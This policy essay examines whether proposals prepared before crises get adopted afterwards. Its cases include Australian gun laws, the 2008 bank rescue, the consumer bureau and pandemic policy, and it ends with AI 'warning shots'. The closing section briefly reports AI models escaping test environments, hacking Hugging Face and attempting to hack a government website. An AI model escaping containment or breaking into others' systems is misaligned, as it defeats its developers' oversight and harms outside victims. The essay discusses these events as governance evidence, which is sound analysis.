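On April 28, 1996, a man with two semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. On May 10, 12 days later, police ministers from Australia's national, state and territory governments agreed on uniform gun laws. This was the fastest of the five reforms and the closest to Friedman's picture of officials picking up an idea that was lying around.

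Simon Chapman, a public health researcher who campaigned for the changes, later wrote a book about them. In its *Introduction*, Chapman reports that the attorney general, Daryl Williams, and the Commonwealth Law Enforcement Board drafted the reforms from the 1990 report of the National Committee on Violence. Australia's governments had set up that committee after a series of mass shootings in the late 1980s. Its report, which the Australian Institute of Criminology published as *Violence: Directions for Australia*, had called for:

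- uniform laws and a computerized national register of all firearms
- licenses only for adults with a good reason to own a gun, after training and a 28-day wait
- secure storage
- sales only through licensed dealers, and tighter limits on ammunition

The 1996 agreement includes all of these in some form. The ministers also went further than the committee, which had wanted to restrict semi-automatic rifles and shotguns to people with a specific need, and to offer a permanent amnesty for people handing in illegal guns. The ministers banned these weapons and pump-action shotguns, with only narrow exemptions, mainly for farmers. They paid owners the market value of the guns they surrendered, using an increase in the levy that funds public health care. They also applied the 28-day wait to each purchase and ruled out self-defense as a reason for owning a gun.

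The committee was one of several groups that had kept these ideas in circulation. *The campaign for gun control*, another chapter of the book, traces the movement to the late 1960s, when the families and friends of two murdered teenagers formed a Committee to Register All Guns. In December 1987, a national summit failed to agree even on banning military-style semi-automatics, and the premier of New South Wales, Barrie Unsworth, walked out saying that reform would take a massacre in Tasmania. His government had overhauled the state's gun laws along lines very similar to the later national scheme, but it lost the 1988 election and its successor overturned the changes. Unsworth's party concluded that gun control was too politically risky to pursue.

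By early 1996, police ministers had discussed guns at 20 of their 29 regular meetings, and about 90% of people polled in Sydney and Melbourne wanted a ban on semi-automatics. Chapman still saw no real prospect of substantial reform. Alan Corbett, a member of the New South Wales parliament, was preparing a gun control bill that had no chance of passing. Campaigners who advised on it hoped it would be "a model Bill lying ready for action in the right political climate".

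Chapman thinks this work mattered because it removed a delay. After a massacre, governments usually express outrage and refer the matter to a committee. By the time the committee reports, the public has lost interest and the gun lobby has campaigned against reform. The Conversation's *The arguments that carried Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* makes the same argument. Advocates had promoted nearly every measure for years, so the ministers didn't need an inquiry to decide what to do.

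An earlier shooting complicates this explanation, because it led to only piecemeal change even though the committee's report was already a year old. In August 1991, a gunman with a military-style semi-automatic killed several people at a shopping mall in Strathfield, Sydney. The federal government banned imports of such weapons that year, and most jurisdictions banned their sale, but Tasmania and Queensland did not. Three states still refused to register all guns.

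Several things were different in 1996. Far more people died, and the shooting was in one of the states that had resisted reform. It came six weeks after the murder of 16 children and their teacher at Dunblane, in Scotland. The day after the Australian shooting, John Howard, who had been prime minister for only 57 days, announced that he would pursue sweeping reforms. Williams had said a month earlier that he intended to seek uniform laws, and ArchivesACT's *Previous Find of the month* (2017) describes work on national gun control that was already under way at the time.

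Chapman rejects the idea that the death toll made reform inevitable, pointing out that many disasters kill more people and change little. This is a good argument that the toll wasn't sufficient, but it may still have been necessary. Chapman concludes that the massacre was almost certainly necessary for reform, but that massacres are rarely if ever sufficient. As a campaigner, Chapman has some reason to emphasize the campaign's role.

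Howard might well have secured a ban on military-style rifles with no report to draw on. It seems much less likely that nine governments would have agreed within 12 days on licensing, storage, registration and sales if nobody had worked out the details. The governments also reached only a political agreement in those 12 days. According to the National Archives of Australia's *Gun law reform letter Prime Minister John Howard*, many farmers and recreational shooters opposed the changes, Howard had to win over the states, and the governments finalized the National Firearms Agreement four months after the shooting. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Port Arthur massacre*, the governments decided to build the national register only in December 2023, 33 years after the committee had recommended one.

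### "Break the Glass" and the bank rescue of 2008

Unlike the Australian proposals, which advocates and expert committees kept under public discussion, the American bank rescue began with a plan that a few officials wrote for internal use. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, recall that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told his staff in February 2008 to explore with the Federal Reserve what the government could do if the mortgage crisis got worse. All three worked at the Treasury at the time. Two of their colleagues, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, put the options into a memo titled "Break the Glass", which went through more than a dozen versions during March and April (Swagel, 2009). In April, the two of them and Paulson took the plan to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

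The memo set out four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. Swagel and Kashkari had forecasts of $250 billion in losses on mortgage securities in mind when they imagined a $500 billion fund.

Congress would have had to approve any of this, and Swagel saw no prospect of that in the spring of 2008, with the economy still growing. Paulson and Bernanke could ask only by announcing that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, and by then it might be too late. Jester and colleagues add that if Congress refused the request, the refusal might set off the panic that the fund was meant to prevent.

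The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. Swagel writes that when Treasury staff looked for ways to stabilize the whole system that week, the options were "familiar" from the spring. On September 20 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. A highly controversial clause barred any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Negotiators added several layers of oversight, but the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205 on September 29. Share prices fell almost 9% that day. The House passed an amended version by 263 to 171 on October 3, 18 days after Lehman's failure.

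The Treasury then set aside the plan it had presented to Congress, which was to buy assets from banks. Paulson had preferred that plan because government ownership of banks seemed wrong to him in principle. But there were more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities to value, and advisers expected that even small test auctions would have to wait until December. Meanwhile, the Dow Jones index fell 18% in the week after the law passed. Buying stakes in banks was faster, and Jester and colleagues estimate that each dollar of new capital allows a bank to lend $8 to $12, whereas a dollar spent on assets buys only a dollar of assets. On October 13, the heads of the nine largest banks came to the Treasury and accepted government investment, under a program that eventually had $250 billion to spend.

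The law allowed this switch because it defined "troubled assets" broadly. Besides mortgages and related securities, the secretary could buy any other financial instrument whose purchase was necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had doubted that buying assets would be enough and had thought it important to get broad powers. This flexibility proved more useful than the memo's preferred option.

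The memo was incomplete as a ready-made proposal. It named the policy the government ended up using, but the Treasury had no workable design for it. Staff had been planning to match investments from private investors, but by October there were almost none to match. The staff wrote the new terms between October 9 and October 13.

The government would almost certainly have tried a bank rescue without the memo. Market participants had for months been urging the Treasury to buy bad assets, and outside economists were calling for capital injections in September. The memo probably saved days of basic discussion when time was short.

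Critics asked why the Treasury hadn't proposed injecting capital from the beginning. Swagel replies that no House Republicans would have voted for such a plan, because opponents would have called it nationalization, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. He also insists that the asset plan was sincere and not a way to get money for something else. These are the accounts of people defending their own decisions, though they agree on most of the sequence of events. Preparing in private left legislators little time to get used to the idea of a huge rescue before voting on it, but promoting the plan openly in the spring could have frightened the markets.

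### A consumer agency from a magazine essay

Elizabeth Warren was a Harvard law professor and held no public office when she proposed a financial product safety commission. According to the Tobin Project's *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009), she first shared a working paper with one of the organization's research groups, then published the idea in the journal *Democracy* in the summer of 2007, before most Americans knew that a financial crisis was coming.

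In *Unsafe at Any Rate*, Warren proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission to protect people who took out mortgages, credit cards and other loans. Warren wrote that nobody could sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but lenders were selling mortgages with a one-in-five chance of the family losing its home. Warren blamed the difference on regulation. A federal commission dealt with dangerous household goods, while responsibility for credit was split among states and agencies whose main task was keeping banks stable. In 2005, companies with no federal supervision made 52% of subprime mortgages, the risky loans to borrowers with weak credit.

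The essay also explained why Congress was unlikely to act. Financial companies had given $133 million to national political campaigns over five years, no consumer lobby had comparable power, and bills against abusive mortgages never got out of committee.

John Edwards, a Democratic presidential candidate, nevertheless adopted the idea for the 2008 election, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. In *Protect Financial Consumers*, Warren and Tyagi (2008) made the toaster argument in *Harper's Magazine* that November, at the height of the financial crisis. By then Congress had also made Warren chair of the panel overseeing the bank rescue.

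Members of both houses introduced bills for the commission in March 2009. Two months later, the Tobin Project published comments from five experts. One of them, the law professor Katherine Porter, agreed that a single agency should protect borrowers but thought loans were more like medicines than toasters, since the same loan can help one person and ruin another. She suggested copying the FDA, with trials of how customers actually use a product and prominent warnings on the most dangerous products. This was softening up in Kingdon's sense, but much of it took place after the crisis had begun.

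By August 2009, the two bills were in committee and the Obama administration had proposed an agency of its own, according to the blog post *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009). Americans for Financial Reform's *Our History* describes a coalition of more than 200 groups that campaigned for the wider reform. President Obama signed the resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Act, on July 21, 2010, about 22 months after Lehman's failure. In the law, Warren's proposed independent commission became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an autonomous body inside the Federal Reserve with a single director.

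Most accounts give Warren much of the credit. Sitaraman (2020), in *The Political Economy of the Removal Power*, writes that the president and Congress took up Warren's proposal and made it central to the reform. *Elizabeth Warren Lost Her Dream Job but Gained a Path to 2020*, a New York Times account based on more than 30 interviews, describes Warren winning over activists and the public while bargaining with members of Congress. Lux, Booth and Creamer (2019), writing in support of Warren's presidential campaign, call the bureau Warren's "brainchild". *Financial Justice*, a book about the campaign for the bureau, also openly supports the bureau, according to Deseret News' *Book review*.

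Kastner's *The power of weak interests in financial reforms* gives more weight to the coalition. Kastner considers the result a paradox because the financial industry would normally have been much stronger than the groups that defeated it. The student thesis *A Tale of Two Movements* compares the bureau with a consumer agency that Ralph Nader, a well-known activist with a clear proposal, failed to establish in the 1970s. It concludes that a policy window and favorable conditions in the policymaking process were among three critical factors.

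After the crash of 2008, with Democrats controlling the presidency and both houses, Congress was very likely to pass some financial reform. A separate consumer agency was much less certain, because legislators could have assigned new consumer rules to the existing bank regulators, as they had done before. Warren's proposal is therefore the best of the five examples of preparation affecting what a government did, although it also needed a sympathetic majority and a large campaign.

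Enactment of the proposal did not give Warren control of the bureau or make the bureau secure. Benner (2010), in *The Elizabeth Warren end run*, reports that key senators refused to accept Warren even as interim head, so the administration bypassed them and appointed her to set the bureau up. *Consumer Financial Protection Law as Poverty Law* describes how, after the 2024 election, the bureau lost its director and its new leadership took significant steps to close it.

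### Comparing the five cases

The last column of the table is a judgment about what would have happened without preparation, which nobody can observe directly.

| Crisis and measure | What existed beforehand | Who kept it alive | Time to adoption | What changed on the way | Likely effect of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937: US drug law | A bill in Congress since 1933 | The FDA and reformers | About 8 months | Companies had to show that new drugs were safe | A broader law |
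| Chernobyl, 1986: two conventions | Two sets of guidelines | The IAEA and its experts | 5 months | Voluntary guidance became narrow treaty duties | Faster drafting |
| Port Arthur, 1996: firearms agreement | A 1990 report and earlier state laws and bills | Campaigners and some officials | 12 days | Wider bans and a paid buyback | A broader and faster agreement |
| Lehman's failure, 2008: bank rescue | A memo with four options | A few Treasury and central bank officials | 18 days | More oversight, then capital instead of asset purchases | A few days saved |
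| Financial crisis, 2008: consumer agency | A 2007 essay | Warren, then a large coalition | About 22 months | A commission became a bureau with one director | Probably a separate agency |

Longer preparation did not bring faster adoption. The Treasury had worked on its plan for a few months, and it became law 18 days after Lehman failed. Warren's idea was already more than a year old by then, but took almost two more years to become law. The Treasury was responding to a panic that got worse each day, so legislators could see the harm in waiting. They faced no comparable pressure to decide on a consumer agency. The time from crisis to law has also varied after shootings. In Canada, Chapman notes, parliament passed a law requiring the registration of all firearms exactly six years after a gunman murdered 14 women in Montreal in 1989.

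The proposals also came from different places. The Treasury and the IAEA already had their own texts when the crisis came. Australia's came from a committee that governments had appointed, and the FDA enforced the law that the 1933 bill would replace. Only Warren's came from outside government, and she had an official position within months of Lehman's failure. A bill from an AI research group would start much like Warren's essay. It would need a candidate, a legislator or an agency to take it up, and probably a coalition to keep defending it after the crisis left the news.

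In three of the cases, officials added or redesigned a central part of the measure after the crisis began: the drug law's safety requirement, Australia's gun buyback, and the Treasury's method of investing in banks. Advocates who have finished a draft therefore still need people who can rewrite it at short notice and who will be present when others rewrite it.

Preparation seems to have made the most difference where governments could have responded without the measure. In 2008 the Treasury had to do something about the banks, and after Chernobyl governments had an obvious reason to agree on notification. Officials would probably have found similar answers by themselves, though more slowly. But Congress could have responded to a poisonous medicine without regulating cosmetics, and to a banking crisis without creating a new agency for borrowers. Those measures passed because people had already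 connected them to the problem and kept arguing for them. Licensing for AI developers would probably belong in this second group, because after a serious accident officials would have to deal with the system that failed, but could do so without licensing the rest of the industry.

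## When do crises fail to bring the change that advocates prepared?

People still write about the drug law of 1938, Australia's firearms agreement and the USA PATRIOT Act because governments adopted them. Crises that changed nothing are easily forgotten, and this selection bias affects academic research as well as popular memory. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) screened 1,388 records from two decades of research and analyzed 86 studies in depth. About 85% of those studies report a change in policy output, such as a new program or an adjustment to an old one.

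That figure is not a success rate, because the reviewers kept only studies that discussed the link between crisis and change. In *From crisis to reform?*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) conclude that research does not confirm the common belief that crises lead to reform. They find that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, though it can help make change possible. To test the link fairly, researchers have to choose the crises before looking at what followed.

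### Disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this kind on floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards. Under a United Nations framework adopted in 2005, governments graded their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk. The researchers tested whether countries' average scores improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 if they had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in the earlier period. They judged each country's disasters against its own past, using baselines of 10 to 40 years.

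Countries with worse disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Accounting for national income, starting scores and the type of hazard did not change this. Chile and Japan, two rich countries, were hit about equally hard relative to their own histories, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none.

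Governments rated their own progress in this study, and the disaster totals combine rare catastrophes with ordinary floods. The result is strong evidence against the idea that more harm automatically brings more reform, but it doesn't directly test Friedman's advice, because the researchers did not record whether any country had a proposal ready. About three quarters of the countries improved over the period anyway. Regular reporting under an international agreement may have contributed more to that improvement than the disasters did, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

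American experience suggests why disasters often fail to lead to prevention. According to Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), residents and local officials want relief and rebuilding after an earthquake or flood. Rebuilding is the best time to strengthen houses or move them off a floodplain, but it is also when people lose interest in doing so, and politicians gain more from prompt relief than from preventing the next disaster. Between 1988 and mid-1996, one federal program for reducing future damage spent less than 2% as much as the government spent on general disaster relief. A later study estimated that each dollar spent on such measures brought four dollars in benefits.

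Birkland counts advocacy groups and existing policy ideas among the conditions for change after a disaster. Disaster prevention had both, and Congress wrote it into law several times, but Birkland concludes that officials had not changed their behavior. In 1997 the federal emergency agency started Project Impact, which helped towns and businesses prepare. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in February 2001. The Bush administration ended the program that year, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million for it. Project Impact had begun as an agency director's initiative, had few local champions, and was too new for there to be firm evidence that it worked.

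A crisis may also change policy in a different field from the one advocates prepared for. Daniel Nohrstedt and Christopher Weible argued in 2010 that the boundaries between policy fields are artificial, and that fields which share laws, instruments and ideas tend to change together after a crisis. Knill, Steinebach and Buitkamp (2022), in *Analysing Policy Proximity through media reporting*, give the example of Covid-19, which began as a health problem and soon changed business support and digital infrastructure. They also point out that scholars usually call two fields close because the fields changed together, which makes the explanation circular. They instead measure closeness separately, by coding which subjects appeared together in about 27,000 reports on Germany's main evening news. Advocates could use the same method before a crisis to see which other subjects journalists already connect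 with theirs.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

Mass shootings are a better test than natural disasters because they are close to random and because each American state makes many of its own gun laws. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) gathered all 20,409 gun bills introduced in the 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, 3,199 of which became law. They matched these bills to 169 mass shootings. They counted a shooting only if it killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or partners of the killer, in a single incident unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime.

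The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a state's lawmaking after a shooting with the change over the same period in states that had no shooting. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected number of bills) = state + year + state trend + β × (shooting in the previous year) + controls

The state term accounts for some legislatures always producing more gun bills than others. The year term removes anything that affects the whole country at once, and β measures the effect of a shooting. They found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the following year by about 15% (a β of about 0.14), or 2.4 more bills in the average state. When they repeated the analysis with randomly invented shootings, the effect disappeared.

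This is a large response, given that mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths in this period. By a rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting prompted as many new bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. Television coverage is a plausible reason, since each additional hour of it after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. So far, the findings support Kingdon.

Most bills never become law, however. The researchers hired eight people, who did not know the purpose of the study, to label summaries of enacted laws as tightening gun restrictions, loosening them, or neither. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on enacted laws in states where Democrats were in control, and no significant overall rise in laws that tightened restrictions.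 The one exception was after shootings with ten or more deaths, when legislatures led by either party tightened the law more often, but that estimate rests on only 11 cases.

The doubling of loosening laws is small in absolute terms, probably one extra law or less. The analysis used only the 37% of laws that both of the study's readers had labeled as tightening or loosening, which is about one law per state per year. The estimates for tightening are imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also can't detect a shooting's effect on Congress or on all states together, because the year term in its model removes nationwide effects.

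Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who expects a crisis to favor their side. The shootings made legislators pay attention to guns without changing what they believed about guns. Republicans also had a proposal ready, to arm more of the people who might stop a killer. In the year after the 2018 shooting that killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns in schools. Texas expanded a similar program after a school shooting there. Florida had also raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 within weeks of the Parkland shooting. This fits the exception for the deadliest shootings.

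Gun owners were also better organized than supporters of gun control. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that gun control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association (NRA), and that opponents of gun control were more likely to write letters and give money. However, Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings happened. A loss of that size in a few counties would rarely change who controls a legislature.

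In the UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin predicts that after future shootings, supporters of gun control will be better informed and readier to promote specific policies than earlier campaigners were. Opponents of gun control are preparing as well. The same article reports that more than 400 cities and towns have passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

### The background-check bill after Sandy Hook

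On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Gun control advocates already had a proposal to extend background checks to private sellers. Federal law required only licensed dealers to check whether a buyer had a disqualifying record. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, the Senate had narrowly voted to require checks at gun shows, but the measure did not pass the House of Representatives.

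In April 2013 two senators, the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Pat Toomey, proposed background checks on gun sales at gun shows and online. To reassure gun owners, they exempted transfers between relatives and friends and prohibited a national gun registry. In polls, around nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks. On April 17 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the amendment, six votes short of the 60 it needed. Only four Republicans voted in favor, and several Democrats from rural states voted against.

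This proposal met most of Kingdon's conditions. It extended a system that already worked, legislators had known about it for over a decade, and its sponsors had softened it. But it didn't match the event. The killer had used guns that his mother bought legally, so, as opponents pointed out, the new checks would not have stopped him. A week after the shooting, the NRA had called for armed guards in every school, an idea that, whatever its merits, addressed school shootings directly. The NRA also had members who would vote on this issue alone, unlike most of the nine in ten people who favored checks.

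The same shooting did lead to stricter laws where supporters of gun control were in power. New York acted within five weeks and Connecticut within four months. Congress passed a narrower federal law in June 2022, almost ten years after Sandy Hook, after an 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. This later measure included extra checks on buyers under 21, so it matched the event much more closely.

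### Covid-19 and preventing the next pandemic

Covid-19, which killed more than a million Americans, was large enough to get the government's attention, and specialists in biological threats were prepared for it. In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and legislators, proposed spending about $10 billion a year for ten years to end the era of pandemics.

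The White House published its own plan that September. It called for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, the largest part for vaccines, with the goal of having enough vaccine for the whole country within 130 days of recognizing a new threat. The administration asked Congress for the first $15 billion in a huge domestic spending bill, which stalled in the Senate. In March 2022, the administration asked for $88 billion over five years, and Congress did not provide it. That same month, House leaders dropped $15.6 billion for the continuing Covid response after a dispute over how to pay for it, while the disease was still killing about a thousand Americans a day.

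Congress had meanwhile spent more than $4 trillion on relief. Birkland found the same pattern, on a far smaller scale, after floods and earthquakes. Prevention received some money, but the $5 billion provided in 2023 for better coronavirus vaccines and treatments came out of existing Covid funds. In December 2022 Congress also created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. By September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was urging President Trump to restore White House capacity and update the national strategies. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) still used the pandemic as a stress test to diagnose failures in the country's biological monitoring.

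In the research that Capano and colleagues reviewed, financial crises most often led to major policy changes, while health crises, including Covid-19, more often led to minor ones. For example, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia made mostly small and temporary changes to social policy during the pandemic.

The international response went further, at least formally. In December 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, according to the WHO. The United States took no part, because President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the organization that January. The member states left the most disputed part of the agreement for a later annex, and they cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex.

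Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The states had planned to finish the annex by May 2026 but missed that date. In June, the WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) asked leaders to help the world "finish what it started". In July, the member states agreed that they needed more talks (WHO, 2026).

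*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a September round that ended without consensus on which pathogens the Pandemic Agreement's annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, or how to set up an advisory group. The mood was calm, and some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. On November 2, the negotiators brought back a French diplomat, Anne-Claire Amprou, to help lead the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The new target for finishing the annex is May 2027, more than seven years after the COVID-19 pandemic began (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

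The two Chernobyl conventions took only five months, but they required little of governments. Under the pandemic annex, countries would give up valuable material, and companies and their host countries would give up part of what they make from it. A text prepared before 2020 could have sped up the drafting but would not have removed this conflict of interest.

### Rules on risky virus research

Some scientists had wanted stricter rules on "gain-of-function" research for years before Covid-19. These experiments give a virus or other pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The US government paused funding for some of them in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017. The pandemic drew far more attention to the subject because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals.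 But for years it did not lead to a ban. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, cited that inaction when arguing about how governments would respond to a warning from AI.

The Biden administration issued a broader review policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. In May 2025, just before it took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to pause or review dangerous gain-of-function projects and to write a new policy. The new policy came out in the summer of 2026. CIDRAP summarized it in the headline *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

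虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research, reports that the government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. The rules appear to cover all pathogens, while earlier ones covered a limited list. An independent committee will review proposals instead of the agencies that fund them, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Extending the policy to privately funded research would require a new law.

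This looks like a late success for people who wanted stricter rules, but some of them are unhappy with it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of tighter oversight, says in the article that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also notes that some supporters of regulation fear the policy's vague wording. About half of the 40 projects that the government has kept paused since 2025 involve tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

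The change came more than six years after the pandemic began, and it followed an election, as Sabatier's theory would predict. Specialists had helped put the subject on the agenda, but the rules were written by a different coalition, which had its own account of where Covid-19 came from. Advocates can convince others that a policy must change without controlling what replaces it.

### Recurring causes of failure

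Several causes operated at once in most of these cases, and none of the studies can say how much each contributed.

Organized opposition did the most visible damage to gun control. The NRA needed only 41 senators to block a bill, whatever the public thought, and its members would punish senators who voted against its position. The disputes over the pandemic annex are similar, since a few governments with a lot to lose can hold up an agreement that most governments want.

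Partisan division is harder to overcome. Where a policy has become a sign of party loyalty, each party sees a new crisis as another reason for what it already wanted, so the same event can build support for opposite laws. Whether a prepared proposal passes then depends on who is in office when the crisis comes, and close association with one party can block it when the other is in power.

Fatigue probably mattered more for Covid-19 than for Sandy Hook, where the Senate voted after only four months. In a long crisis, people can tire of the subject before officials have time to discuss prevention. Boin and ’t Hart add that the pandemic's length made it hard to sustain one convincing explanation of it, because the evidence kept changing. Advocates may therefore do best to seek prevention money in the first relief bill, when legislators are already spending.

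Opponents can easily answer a proposal that would not have prevented the event, as they did with the background checks in the Manchin–Toomey amendment. The 1938 drug law also included provisions unrelated to the event behind it, such as rules on cosmetics, but its safety test would plainly have kept the poison off the market, and the other provisions passed along with it. The Manchin–Toomey amendment had no provision that would plainly have prevented the shooting. A broad proposal is easier to defend if at least one of its provisions would have prevented the event.

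Finally, governments can adopt a measure and then not carry it out. The towns Birkland studied had laws on reducing disaster damage but kept building as before. The Pandemic Agreement was written as a binding treaty, but no country has yet been able to sign it. This failure is the easiest to overlook, because a researcher who counts only new laws and treaties would record it as a success.

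## Would an AI warning shot come in time and be understood?

After an AI incident, people might not agree on what happened, because the evidence could be in a company's private records. After a flood or a mass shooting, by contrast, they mostly agree on what happened and argue about the remedy. The first AI incident that nobody can explain away could also come after officials have lost the ability to act on it.

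### Five kinds of warning shot

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria for an effective warning. The event has to be plausible, early, vivid, sudden and surprising. People have to blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result, and a workable policy has to be available. The events people usually have in mind differ in which criteria they meet and in how officials would learn of them.

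| Event | Who would probably learn of it first | How clear the cause would be | Policy it would seem to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible accident, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car | Victims, the public and officials, at about the same time | Fairly clear if one company ran the system | Safety standards and liability for that product |
| Misuse with casualties, such as an engineered disease | Hospitals and emergency services, who might not suspect AI | Disputed, perhaps permanently | Limits on access to powerful models, or more spending on defense |
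| A model caught acting against its developer | The developer, or the owner of a system the model has entered | Clear as to what the model did, disputed as to why | Better containment, or a halt to more capable models |
| A laboratory's own alarming test result | The developer's staff | Clear within the test, uncertain outside it | Mandatory testing and disclosure |
| A leak or resignation | The company's staff, then journalists | Dependent on documents and the person's credibility | Whistleblower protection and outside investigation |

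A company can react quickly to an accident when everyone knows who is responsible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that Uber suspended testing of self-driving cars within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The companies behind deepfake tools, which make realistic fake images and recordings of people, showed no comparable restraint. The paper attributes the difference to control, since anonymous users decide how deepfake tools are used. Its statistics only weakly support this. It compared the reported risk from self-driving cars in the six months before and after each of 17 events, and the change after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, for example, could easily have been chance (adjusted p = 0.705). A pause by one company is also much narrower than rules for the whole AI industry.

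Misuse of AI that killed many people would alarm everyone, but investigators might never connect the deaths to AI. As *Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains, an AI company could search its records for the conversations that helped the attacker. But the company might have deleted them or might prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would split the work across several accounts or use a model that no company monitors. Even a proven link could lead governments to buy more AI, because the same technology could help them respond to the next disease. Alarm about hacking has already led to calls for defense. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* describes an open letter with more than 100 signatories about protecting hospitals and other organizations from AI-enabled attacks.

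Even when records show exactly what a model did against its developer's wishes, people may disagree about how to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, who took this as a warning not to make models smarter, and Zahra Timsah, the head of an AI governance company, who expected pressure for stricter testing and better containment. Both readings fit the facts but would lead to very different laws. Sometimes outsiders can't even identify whose model was involved. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, but the lab could not confidently attribute the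 attempts to OpenAI.

A test result or a resignation harms nobody, so its effect depends even more on who describes it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that the Hugging Face incident got attention partly because the AI companies stressed that it mattered. Evidence that an Anthropic model could escape its test environment had been available since April, deep in a 244-page technical document. The essay offers this only as a suspicion, and the later incident may also have drawn attention because it had an outside victim and involved a previously unknown software flaw. A resignation makes an easier news story than a long document, but unless the person resigning provides documents, the public mostly learns what one insider believes.

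### Soares's argument from the pandemic

Soares had long doubted that governments would respond well even to a clear warning. Writing as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares based this on the response to Covid-19. The argument has four premises:

1. The pandemic was a warning shot for biological risks, and an enormous one.
2. Advocates tried hard to get governments to ban gain-of-function research and fund better defenses, and achieved approximately nothing.
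3. Controlling AI is much harder. Gain-of-function research has few supporters and often depends on public money, while AI has huge commercial backing and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
4. Governments that fail at the easier task after a warning will also fail at the harder one.

Soares considered two objections. The first was that AI might need only small government interventions, a view Soares admitted to not really understanding. The second was that sympathetic advisers might be more senior by the time a warning came. Soares had some sympathy for this, but asked why the "voices of reason" would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

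Some readers of So8res's post questioned the first premise. Fabian Schimpf pointed out that officials attributed Covid-19 to natural spread from animals, so governments may not have seen it as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger replied that governments had also neglected vaccines, which protect against natural viruses too. Bensinger's reply is convincing, but Schimpf's point still matters for AI, because officials can only act on a warning if they recognize it as one. Another commenter expected people to explain away an AI incident by blaming the company's chief executive.

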